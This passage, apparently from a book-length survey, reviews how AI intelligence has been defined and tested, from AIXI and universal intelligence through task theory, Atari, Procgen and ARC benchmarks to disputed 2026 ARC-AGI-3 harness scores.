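The same construction works for any other computable policy. Leike and Hutter give the example of a policy that predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the rest wrong. An AIXI that is dogmatic about this policy is right a third of the time, which is worse than flipping a coin. A bad reference machine does less harm to an agent that only makes predictions, because such an agent sees the correct answer after every guess, whereas an agent that acts sees only the consequences of what it did. For the predicting agent, changing the machine adds only a limited number of mistakes.

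Requiring a short translation program to and from a respectable machine would not exclude every dogmatic machine. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to run the respectable machine's programs, and the translator in the opposite direction is also fairly short if the policy is as simple as doing nothing. Someone would also have to choose the respectable machine. Leike and Hutter cite an attempt to find a natural one by comparing how easily machines simulate each other, but the calculation had no solution.

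Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than its beliefs recommend. Leike and Hutter describe such an agent, whose average performance eventually approaches the best available, whatever the reference machine. However, it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, where the best available reward is very low and easy to get. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of reference machine.

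### Simple worlds and the real one

Even a reasonable reference machine gives most of the weight to very simple environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that about 16 environments, with a complexity of four bits or less, would account for about 95 per cent of the weight. Alexander complains that environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex. If the shortest program for a realistic kitchen were a million bits long, the kitchen's weight would be 2^(−1,000,000), and an agent's performance there would make no detectable difference to its score.

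Legg and Hutter argue for favoring simple environments because this rewards agents for using Occam's razor. Hibbard objected that this confuses questions with answers. A shorter program is a better explanation of what an agent has seen, but in this test the programs are the questions, and longer ones are harder. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

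Weighting all environments equally would be worse, though. In *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2011), Hibbard proved that every agent gets the same score if the measure uses only finite environments that never return to an earlier state and gives equal weight to all those of the same size. The past then gives no information about the future, so there is nothing to learn. A useful measure has to favor some environments, and it makes sense to favor those with regularities. There are still many languages to choose from for describing them.

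Defenders of the measure have proposed two kinds of reference machine. A very simple one, such as BF, leaves little room for deliberate bias but emphasises abstract puzzles. Legg and Veness suggested that a complex machine should resemble the real world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, so that each challenge is about as likely in the test as in reality. Hibbard preferred an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, because numbers describe most of the physical world. A realistic machine would give an environment such as a kitchen a sensible weight, but its designers would have to decide what the real world contains and how common each part is, which the measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

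Recent work has not overturned the negative results. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats that a bad prior can prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, still treat AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence. They concede that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice, and that one can reasonably doubt whether average performance over all computable worlds is the right measure for useful AI.

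Genewein and colleagues suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a large model to predict it. On this view, a language model trained on internet text is a rough approximation of the predictor inside AIXI that is feasible to compute. The weight given to kitchens depends on how often they appear in the data, so nobody has to write it down. People still choose the sources, and the method helps little with a kitchen unlike anything in them. Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

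The universal measure covers every computable goal, including opposite ones, so data of this kind does not determine what an agent should do in a particular kitchen. For each environment that rewards tidying, another that is about equally simple rewards making a mess, and the AIQ test samples both equally often. An agent with a high score would quickly learn from the rewards which environment it was in. A real kitchen has no such rewards unless a person or a program supplies them.

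## Required properties and a theory of tasks, 2009 to 2023

In October 2009 researchers met at the University of Tennessee to plan a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human abilities. They asked what a test world must be like for success in it to count as progress, rather than trying to average over all computable worlds. Adams, Arel and colleagues set out the group's answer in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). They thought Legg and Hutter's mathematics useful, but pointed out that human intelligence is biased towards the kinds of environment it develops in, and that nobody had worked out how to formalise those environments.

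### Eight characteristics and a set of milestones

The group started from eight characteristics that Laird and Wray (2010), in *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI*, considered important for human-level intelligence. In the modified version they are:

1. The environment is complex, with diverse objects that interact and have a rich structure of their own.
2. The environment is dynamic and open.
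3. Regularities that matter for the tasks exist at several time scales.
4. Other agents affect how well the agent does.
5. Tasks can be complex, diverse and novel.
6. Interactions between the agent, the environment and the tasks are complex and limited.
7. The agent has limited computing resources.
8. The agent exists continually, over a long period.

Adams and colleagues added the structure of objects and the openness of the environment. In an open environment, the agent can't rely on a fixed library of objects, relations and events. A kitchen is open in this sense, but chess is not, because it has only six kinds of piece. A kitchen also has several time scales, since milk boils over in seconds and bread goes stale in days.

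The group also warned that unless researchers specify the agent, its tasks and its environment well, they may produce "a convincing demonstration" that others can hardly repeat or compare with their own work. Nearly every project that gave an AI a body had done so in its own incompatible way. RoboCup, a robot football competition, was an exception because some of its leagues made every team use the same commercial robot and change only the software. But football was too narrow to test general intelligence.

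Adams and colleagues announced seven scenarios as milestones and described six:

- General video-game learning: the agent gets only picture, sound and controller, and has to learn games that its developers have not seen.
- Preschool: a robot or virtual agent plays with blocks and balls, talks with people and acts out roles.
- Reading: the agent works through the school reading curriculum and takes the children's tests.
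- Story and scene comprehension: it watches a film and retells it in words, or turns a story into a film.
- School: it joins a real high school class as a character on a big screen, with hidden staff translating speech and gestures for it if necessary.
- The Wozniak test, after a remark by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak: a robot knocks at an unfamiliar house, finds the kitchen and makes coffee to the householder's taste.

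The seventh point on their map of the milestones is the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson's standard for human-level AI. By that standard, machines must be able to do most of the tasks people do for pay.

The group checked the reading scenario against the eight characteristics and found that it easily met most of them. Books do not change while someone reads them, but the agent has to reason about the changing worlds they describe. Language models can now pass school reading tests, even with no memory of earlier conversations. A scenario can therefore meet most of the characteristics without requiring the agent to have the long, continual existence described in item eight.

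In the Wozniak test, the robot may ask the householder for details missing from the task specification, such as where the coffee is. The householder has no connection with the team that built the robot. Adams and colleagues expected cheating to be extremely difficult because programming the movements for every coffee maker and kitchen in advance would cost too much.

They worried more about long lists of fixed tasks, because a developer could write a specialised program for each task and add a switch that selects the right one. They proposed setting a few dozen fairly broad tasks in an environment that nobody had picked in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool. They admitted that this was much less well specified than a chess contest, which is hard to reconcile with their own warning. Making a test less precise deters specialised programs but makes results harder to repeat and compare.

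### Too little knowledge and too little time

The seventh characteristic is central to the computer scientist Pei Wang's definition of intelligence. Talevi (2023) explains in *Meaning Generation in Autonomous Grounded Systems* that Wang assumes an intelligent system never has enough knowledge, time or other resources for its tasks and must do its best with what it has. Wang therefore defines intelligence as the ability to adapt under those conditions. AIXI is at the opposite extreme because it considers every computable environment and has no time limit for each move.

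Wang regards limited knowledge and time as the normal condition of intelligence. A robot that has to tidy a stranger's kitchen before guests arrive faces both limits, because it does not know where everything belongs and has little time to find out. A test that supplies complete rules and sets no time limit leaves out this condition.

### A theory of tasks

Kristinn Thórisson's group at Reykjavik University took up this assumption and tried to make task design a form of engineering. Aircraft designers can change the wind speed or runway length in a simulation and understand what the change means for the aircraft. AI researchers had no theory that let them do the same with their tasks. In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues called the search for a single standard set of tests futile. Thórisson and colleagues explain in their 2016 paper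 that such a set would have to suit every AI system and still distinguish between any two. It would also go out of date, and developers would build systems specialized for it. If a theory could relate different tasks to each other, researchers could compare two systems that had never done the same task.

The paper lists six things that a task theory should make possible:

1. Comparing tasks, whether or not they are similar.
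2. Describing a task more abstractly or more concretely.
3. Estimating the time, energy and other resources it takes, and the cost of errors.
4. Measuring aspects of its complexity, such as how much the agent can observe and how late feedback arrives.
5. Breaking it down into subtasks.
6. Building new tasks by combining or varying old ones, or from a specification.

The theory defines a world as W = ⟨V, F, S₀, D, R⟩. V is the set of variables, which covers everything that can change or have a value. F is the dynamics, which turn each state into the next. S₀ is the starting state. D gives each variable's domain, the range of values it can take. R contains invariant relations, which hold in every state. In a kitchen, one could be that no mug is in two places at once. An environment is the part of the world that matters for a particular task or agent.

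A complete state gives every variable a value. A partial state covers only some of the variables and allows a margin of error, such as an oven temperature between 178 and 182 degrees. Goals are partial states, because people seldom care about every variable and no sensor is perfectly precise. A problem consists of a starting state, goal states to reach and failure states to avoid.

The agent has a body and a controller. The body is part of the task-environment and is just two lists of variables, those the controller can read and those it can set. The controller is the AI system, and the theory does not cover what goes on inside it. Researchers can therefore give the same body to different controllers, or work out the most a body could do before anyone builds a controller for it.

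A problem becomes a task when someone assigns it to an agent. Two agents in the same world with the same goal have different tasks if one gets a full description in advance and the other gets only a reward when it reaches certain states.

### Driving with ten joules of fuel

Thórisson and colleagues illustrate the theory with a car on a frictionless surface. The car has a mass of 2 kilograms, starts at position 2 metres and has 10 joules of fuel. The controller can observe only the position and can set only the power, from 0 to 10 joules per second. The goal is to get the car past 10 metres in under 5 seconds with energy remaining.

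All the fuel goes into motion, so the energy burned equals ½ × mass × velocity². With a mass of 2, the velocity is the square root of the energy burned. At full power the fuel lasts one second, and the car reaches √10 = 3.162 metres per second. At constant power, the average velocity from a standing start is two thirds of the final velocity, so the car covers 2.108 metres in that second. It coasts the remaining 5.892 metres in 5.892 / 3.162 = 1.863 seconds, for a total of 2.863 seconds.

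The paper also considers a constant 0.15 joules per second. The time t then satisfies

⅔ × √(0.15 × t) × t = 8

which gives 9.865 seconds and leaves 8.52 joules in the tank. Both of the paper's times are correct, but neither plan achieves the goal as written. The first ends with no fuel when there should be some left, and the second misses the deadline. A short burst of full power works.

| Plan | Time (seconds) | Energy left (joules) | Goal achieved |
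|---|---|---|---|
| Full power for 1 second, then coast | 2.863 | 0 | No |
| 0.15 joules per second throughout | 9.865 | 8.52 | No |
| Full power for 0.27 seconds, then coast | 4.96 | 7.3 | Yes |

Without the deadline, the task would have no minimum amount of fuel, because on a frictionless surface even the gentlest push would eventually get the car there. Thórisson and colleagues therefore hold that every realistic task has a deadline and an energy budget, and they cite Wang's point that leaving these out amounts to assuming infinite resources.

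Small changes to the car produce a family of related tasks. With a friction coefficient of 0.1, friction uses up 0.1 × 2 × 9.81 = 1.96 joules per metre, or 15.7 joules over the 8 metres. The car has only 10 joules, so no controller can succeed. The task becomes impossible above a coefficient of about 0.064. A researcher can calculate this before testing any agents, and so avoid blaming an agent for failing an impossible task.

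The sensors can change as well. If the position reading arrives half a second late, a car moving at 3.16 metres per second is already 1.58 metres past the reported position. That hardly matters for crossing a line, but it does for parking. The paper suggests a version in which the car must also stop. Nothing in the original car's dynamics can slow it down, so the designer must also add friction or a motor that can push backwards to make this version solvable.

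To compare tasks, Thórisson and colleagues suggest dividing the number of action sequences that solve a task by the number of possible sequences. This gives the probability that an agent acting at random will succeed. Such an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing the code of a three-digit lock in one try. For two tasks in a row, Thórisson and colleagues multiply the probabilities, so the chance of opening two such locks, with one try each, is 1 in 1,000,000. This only works if the first task doesn't affect the second, so it would fail for two drives on one tank of fuel. Hernández-Orallo (2015) worked on the same problems of difficulty, composition and decomposition in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, for a theory meant to cover people, animals and machines.

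### Software for building task families

The group had already proposed a small language for writing such tasks. In *Towards Flexible Task Environments for Comprehensive Evaluation of Artificial Intelligent Systems*, Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues listed eleven properties that a designer should be able to adjust, including randomness, the number of agents and whether the agent can undo its mistakes. Their example task, in which an agent moves around a grid towards a goal, takes 21 lines to describe. Changing one or two of those lines can make the goal drift back and forth, or let the agent see it only at every other step. The group built tasks of about the same logical complexity as *Pong* and *Pac-Man*. They also noted that a small change in the code can have a large effect on the task, which makes it harder to judge from their descriptions how similar two tasks are.

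*FraMoTEC* (Thorarensen, Thórisson and colleagues, 2016) turned the theory into a working prototype. Designers assemble a task from objects, sensors, motors and goals, and the software plots the least energy needed for each finishing time. In one test, a standard learning algorithm practised a one-dimensional car race from starting points close to the goal, then from more distant ones. A harder version added a plotter that had to be switched on at the right position and locked the car in place. A controller written for the plotter task did much better than the learner, but it never improved. Another hand-written controller had to bring 10 variables to their targets, then 20, and doubling the number of variables less than doubled the time and energy it used.

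These tests show that the software can run and compare simple tasks. They don't test whether the theory can predict how a change will affect a task, which is its central promise. Thorarensen and colleagues did not examine how an extra dimension or goal changes the minimum time and energy, which they left to future work.

### A curriculum of bytes

Other researchers arranged tasks in order of difficulty. In 2015 Tomas Mikolov, Armand Joulin and Marco Baroni proposed an environment, later called CommAI, in which a machine would learn by exchanging bits with its teacher. The Czech company GoodAI built the first round of a public contest, the General AI Challenge, on CommAI. *General AI Challenge Round One* (Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues, 2017) describes the rules.

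At every step, the environment sends the agent one byte and a reward of −1, 0 or 1, and the agent sends one byte back. The agent isn't told when one task ends and the next begins. The more advanced tasks involve simple grammars, such as deciding whether a string of characters belongs to a given language. These are easy for an educated person but very hard for an agent that starts with no knowledge and seldom gets a reward, so GoodAI broke them down into easier "micro-tasks" that teach the necessary skills one at a time. To move on, the agent must solve several examples in a row quickly enough. The winner would be the agent that finished a hidden curriculum in the fewest steps, within 24 hours.

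The contest aimed to measure whether earlier learning helps with later learning. An agent passes this part if it needs fewer steps for task 3 after learning tasks 1 and 2 than it would have needed without them. It must also remember old tasks:

steps for task 2 after learning 1, 2 and 3 ≤ c × steps for task 2 after learning 1 and 2

The rules describe c only as "some constant of the agent". If c is 100, an agent could take 100 times as long as before to do task 2 and still pass, so the condition excludes little unless someone sets a limit on c.

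Feyereisl and colleagues also sought an objective way to order tasks and proposed statistical complexity, which is roughly the number of bits about the past that a predictor must store to predict the future as well as possible. A sequence that alternates between A and B needs one bit, to record which letter came last. A series of fair coin tosses needs none, because earlier tosses don't help predict later ones. Kolmogorov complexity, which is used to define universal intelligence, is instead very high for a long series of coin tosses. Statistical complexity seems better suited to a curriculum, since there is nothing to learn from coin tosses, but the paper gives only preliminary figures for a few tasks.

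The paper describes the contest's design but reports no results from competitors, so it cannot show whether agents learned gradually. The hidden curriculum differed from the public one, and competitors had to prepare for a distribution of curricula after seeing a single example. Feyereisl and colleagues acknowledged that this might be too difficult and that competitors might have to write more curricula themselves.

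### From physics to causes

*Towards a Theory of Causally Grounded Tasks* (Belenchia, 2021), a master's thesis that Thórisson co-supervised, rebuilt task theory around causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The diagram shows how to divide a task into parts. For example, opening a three-digit bicycle lock has three subgoals if each digit has its own wheel, but two if one wheel sets two of the digits at once.

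The thesis separates a task's intricacy from its difficulty. Intricacy is the smallest number of cause-and-effect models needed to capture everything on the way to the goal, and it is the same for every agent. Difficulty is the part of the intricacy that a particular agent has not yet mastered. For example, a lamp might come on when three switches are in the right positions, which leaves eight combinations to try. Adding 997 unconnected switches doesn't change the intricacy, but an agent that tests one switch at a time may waste hours on them. An agent that sets all 1,000 at random still has a one in eight chance each time, so the extra difficulty depends on how the agent approaches the task.

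Belenchia points out that intricacy rises with the level of detail, so an atom-by-atom description of the lock would be extremely intricate. Intricacy is not fully objective, because someone has to choose the level, just as they have to choose the reference machine for universal intelligence.

Wang and a colleague, Patrick Hammer, had raised a more basic objection to using objective causes. They argued that an agent never knows enough to identify the true causes of anything, so it should learn what tends to follow what. Belenchia replies that the causal diagram is for the designer, who is assumed to know everything about the task, while the agent needs only useful models. This is a good answer for a task involving a bicycle lock, but a much weaker one for a task in a stranger's kitchen, because there the designer also lacks the knowledge.

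Belenchia proposed testing the theory by giving carefully analysed tasks to Wang's reasoning system NARS, to AERA from Thórisson's group, and to a reinforcement learner, to see whether the tasks were as hard for them as predicted. The thesis does not include such a test, and Belenchia accepts that the theory may not meet all six requirements. Talevi later used task theory to define what information means to an agent. For example, an apple means something to a hungry agent because eating it would serve a goal. This extended the theory to the agent's mind, which the 2016 paper had deliberately left out.

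### The cost of a complete model

Thórisson and colleagues concede that even washing the dishes or going out to buy bread involves many variables and dynamics. They want to model only the most important aspects, but deciding which those are is like knowing which of the 1,000 switches are connected to the lamp. The driving example has six variables, and one multiplication gives the amount of friction the car can overcome. In a real kitchen, someone would first have to measure how much the drawer sticks and how greasy the handle is.

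The problem that task theory was meant to solve remains unsolved. *RobotAgentBench* and *Housekeep* both test tidying, but nobody can tell from their scores which agent tidies better, because the benchmarks use different homes, sensors and scoring rules. Software can now generate tasks for language models automatically, but this does not by itself put the tasks on a common scale.

General video-game learning, the first of the 2012 milestones, required much less modelling because the programmers of commercial games had already written the dynamics, controls and scoring.

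## Game suites, generated levels and hidden tasks, 2013 to 2026

The Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, had more than 500 games with ready-made rules and scores. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2013) connected learning agents to an emulator, a program that imitates the console on an ordinary computer. The agent receives the screen image, 160 by 210 pixels, and chooses from 18 actions: nine joystick positions, each with or without the fire button. The reward is usually the change in the score. The researchers only had to find where each game kept its score in the console's memory and how it signalled the end of play. The games were also made by people with no stake in any learning method.

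Bellemare and colleagues tuned their methods on five games and tested them on 50 others. Two years later, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind, used one network design and one set of learning settings for 49 games. The networks got more than 75 per cent of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. But a new network learned each game from scratch, over about 38 days' worth of play, and was not tested on a game it had never practised. By 2020 another DeepMind system, Agent57, had passed the human benchmark on all 57 games in what had become the standard set. These results were good evidence that one method could learn many games, but little evidence about whether a trained agent could cope with a new one.

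In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues trained an agent to play *Breakout*, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The agent's score fell sharply when they moved the paddle slightly closer to the bricks.

The emulator also started every game in the same way, and the same button presses always had the same results. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) describes a program called the Brute, which searches for a good sequence of presses and then replays it without looking at the screen. It could compete with learning agents on some games, much as one would expect from Alexander's proof about environments without randomness. Machado and colleagues recommended making the console repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the agent chose, so that a memorised sequence would soon fall out of step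 with the game.

### Gym and Universe

In 2016 the AI company OpenAI released Gym, a collection of environments with a common interface. A "reset" command starts an attempt and returns the first observation. A "step" command takes an action and returns the next observation, the reward and whether the attempt is over. Researchers could move an algorithm from a simulated robot to an Atari game with little new code. Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, who describe the design in *OpenAI Gym* (2016), also gave each environment a version number so that researchers would not compare scores from before and after a change. Gym standardised the form of a task specification, but whoever added an environment still had to write its dynamics and reward.

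Universe, which OpenAI released that December, was supposed to remove most of that work. The agent saw a computer screen's pixels and sent key presses and mouse movements, so in principle researchers could turn any program into an environment without access to its code. Universe launched with more than 1,000 environments, including browser games and small tasks on web pages. OpenAI hoped to train a single agent that would use its experience in some environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly.

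The rewards were harder to get. For games, software could read the score from the screen, but a website for booking flights has no score, so researchers had to build miniature web pages with built-in tests for success. The programs also ran in real time over a remote connection, so delays were unpredictable and researchers could not speed up a slow game as they could with an emulator. In 2018 OpenAI replaced Universe with Gym Retro, which went back to running console games in emulators.

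Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on the project, later said that it came too early, because an agent that starts by pressing keys at random rarely finds a reward. Today's language-model agents operate computers through screenshots, keyboard and mouse, but they have learned from text and images what a "Buy" button is for before they first click one.

### Agents that memorised their levels

OpenAI used Gym Retro to separate training from testing within a single series of games. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) assigned 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* to training and 11 to testing. After practising on the training levels, the best agent played each test level for about 18 hours and averaged 3,128 points. People who practised for two hours and then played each test level for one hour averaged 7,438.

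Commercial games have too few levels to show how much variety an agent needs in training, so Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built CoinRun for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In this game, a program generates each level from a number. The agent starts at the left, jumps over pits and enemies, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin at the far right. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Agents trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of those levels but only about two thirds of the new ones. Agents still overfitted substantially with up to about 4,000 training levels, and even with 16,000 they did noticeably worse on new levels than on those they had trained on.

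Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues extended the method to 16 games, including CoinRun, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In the full version of this suite, Procgen, an agent trains on 500 levels of a game for 200 million steps and is then tested on levels from the generator's full range. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test scores. Beyond a certain point, adding levels also improved scores on the training levels, even though agents had more to learn.

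In another Procgen experiment, agents played the levels in a fixed order and had to finish each one to reach the next, as in many commercial games. The agents got steadily further, but Cobbe and colleagues then shuffled the levels and found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

A generator can produce any number of levels, but only of the kinds its designer programmed. The coin in CoinRun is always at the right-hand end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels, then tested them with the coin elsewhere. The agents often ran past it to the end of the level. Nothing in training had distinguished "get the coin" from "go right", so more levels from the same generator would not have helped. Later generators adapt their levels to the learner, but still within a range that someone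 has set.

### How a few test cases can pick the wrong winner

Testing on too few cases can also mislead researchers about which learning method is best. Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022) call this task underspecification in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*. For example, "controlling traffic lights" is a family of problems, because junctions differ in layout and traffic volume. Researchers commonly test on a few members of such a family and report the result as if it applied to all of them. Jayawardana and colleagues tested methods across whole families of traffic light and standard control problems, and often got a substantially different ranking.

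Suppose that 80 per cent of a large city's junctions are quiet and 20 per cent are busy. Method A saves 10 seconds per car at quiet junctions but adds 60 at busy ones. Method B saves 2 seconds everywhere. Averaged over junctions, A's saving is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4 seconds

so B is better. But if researchers test on three junctions chosen at random, the chance that all three are quiet is 0.8³, or 51 per cent. In that case A appears to save 10 seconds and wins easily. With 20 junctions, A still wins if no more than two of them are busy, which happens about 21 per cent of the time.

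Repeating the test at the same three junctions would reduce the error from luck in training, but not the error from the choice of junctions. If the researchers pick the junctions by hand, nobody can calculate the chance of a wrong ranking.

Testing on the whole family of tasks takes much more work, and someone must still define the family. Averaging over junctions gives a quiet junction the same weight as the busiest one in the city, while averaging over cars gives busier junctions more weight and could rank a different method first.

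### Chollet's measure of intelligence

A larger sample of test cases protects against an unlucky choice, but developers can still prepare for the test. François Chollet, then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge, as the makers of chess programs did, or by using more training data. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game *Dota 2* in 2019, had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years. When it was opened to the public, some players found ways to beat it within days.

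Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For systems that reach the same skill at a task, the core of the formula is

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training material does not already contain. For example, two systems with priors of 0.2 might reach the same skill at a task whose generalisation difficulty is 0.6. If one needs 0.1 units of experience and the other needs 1 unit, the first scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.1) = 2 and the second scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 1) = 0.5. Unlike universal intelligence, this measure gives a low score to a huge table of memorised answers.

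The full formula averages over a chosen range of tasks, and Chollet recommended the range that people can handle. The formula measures information by Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate a real system's score, and the same is true of universal intelligence.

A practical test has to control priors and experience in some other way. The test tasks must be new to the developer as well as absent from the training data, because a developer who knows the tasks can build the solutions into the system. The 2014 General Video Game Playing Competition had already worked this way, scoring programs on ten games that the entrants had never seen.

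### Puzzles that the developer has not seen

Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI-1), consists of puzzles made of colored grids. A typical puzzle might show three pairs of grids. In each pair, the first grid has green outlines on black, and the second is the same except that the black squares inside closed outlines are yellow. The solver gets a new first grid and must produce the matching second grid exactly. The puzzles require only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, simple geometry and counting. Chollet kept some of the puzzles secret for testing.

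The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the secret puzzles, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Its program searched through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the prize-winning entry scored 53.5 per cent, using networks that adjusted to each puzzle's examples before answering. Another team, MindsAI, scored 55.5 per cent but was not eligible because it did not release its code. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 87.5 per cent, using an enormous amount of computation.

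ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles in which several rules interact or the solver has to work out what a symbol means. People spend an average of about 300 seconds on each, compared with 30 for the first version. The winning contest entry of 2025 scored 24 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner in December 2026 scored 91.25 per cent. Contest systems run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard, given four graphics processors and twelve hours. In this system, several agents separately write programs that turn the input grid into the output grid and test them on the puzzle, and another agent inspects and revises their answers.

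Keeping the puzzles secret doesn't hide what kind of puzzles they are. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar ones, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. If the invented puzzles cover the possibilities densely enough, the secret ones are no longer very new. The foundation reports that this has probably happened to both versions, whether or not anyone intended it. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received a puzzle as plain numbers, its reasoning used ARC's color code, in which 3 is green, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This shows that the model was familiar with the format, but not how much of its score came from that familiarity.

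### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with short games. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover them by trying things. In one public game, the player moves a block around a maze. Certain tiles change a symbol in the corner of the screen, and the player can finish the level only when that symbol matches another one.

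The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. The controls are at most five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. Nothing moves until the player does, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers excluded letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". They also wanted every game to be new, so they compared games in pairs by looking for a single program that solved both. They considered two games too similar if that program was less than half as long as two separate programs combined.

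The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and deliberately different in kind, so that practice on the public ones has limited use.

An agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. For each completed level, the score is

(human actions / agent's actions)²

with a limit on the credit for beating the human figure. An agent that takes 20 actions where people take 10 gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 would get 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

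At launch, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. An agent that finished only the first level of every five-level game, using twice as many actions as people, would score 1/15 × 25 = 1.7 per cent. So the models were either failing even the introductory levels or using far more actions than people to finish them.

The foundation states that humans can solve all of the games. By this it means that ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the game qualified if at least two of them finished it. The human figure for a level comes from the people who completed that level, so it describes a fairly successful player rather than the average person who was tested.

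### The disputed scores of 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, and Faisal give results for some other models.

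| Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | not given |

On the standard harness, scores rose from Sol's 7.8 per cent to Astra's 62.7, a very large improvement for two models released within months of each other. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8 with Astra's 99.9, which, as Constantin points out, came from a different harness.

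OpenAI had argued for the adapter in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent in OpenAI's own comparison.

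The foundation had originally planned to keep harnesses off its official leaderboard, because a developer can put a lot of human ingenuity into one. It had tested a harness that researchers at Duke University built around a few of the public games. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but stayed at 0 on another. NVIDIA (2026) announced that its agent system had raised Claude Opus 5 from 30 to 100 per cent. This result calls for similar caution, because it was on the public games, where the foundation's own demonstration program also gets 100 per cent by replaying human moves.

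Preserving a model's reasoning is a different kind of help because it gives the model no hints about the games. The people in the testing center could also remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, so the adapter arguably makes the comparison with humans fairer. However, each company's adapter may work differently, which makes it harder to compare companies fairly. Preserving reasoning between moves raised Astra's score by 37 points, so what an agent may remember is part of the task specification.

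The tests are expensive. Astra's standard run cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 private games in that set, and the adapter run cost about $342 a game. The foundation paid its human players $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, for a total of $13 to $21 a game. On the standard harness, Astra cost more to run with less reasoning. At medium effort, the run cost $48,090 and scored only 38.6 per cent, because Astra needed many more moves.

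OpenAI presented the 99.9 per cent as a sign that AGI had arrived, but the foundation did not. The foundation reported that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels and wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in a compact notation of its own. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of language models, called the system impressive but argued that nobody yet knew how robust this ability was. He expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. According to Faisal, the contest's organisers see the same abilities behind the year's mathematical results, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Those results don't settle the disagreement, because proofs can be checked and Marcus expected the best performance on tasks with checkable answers.

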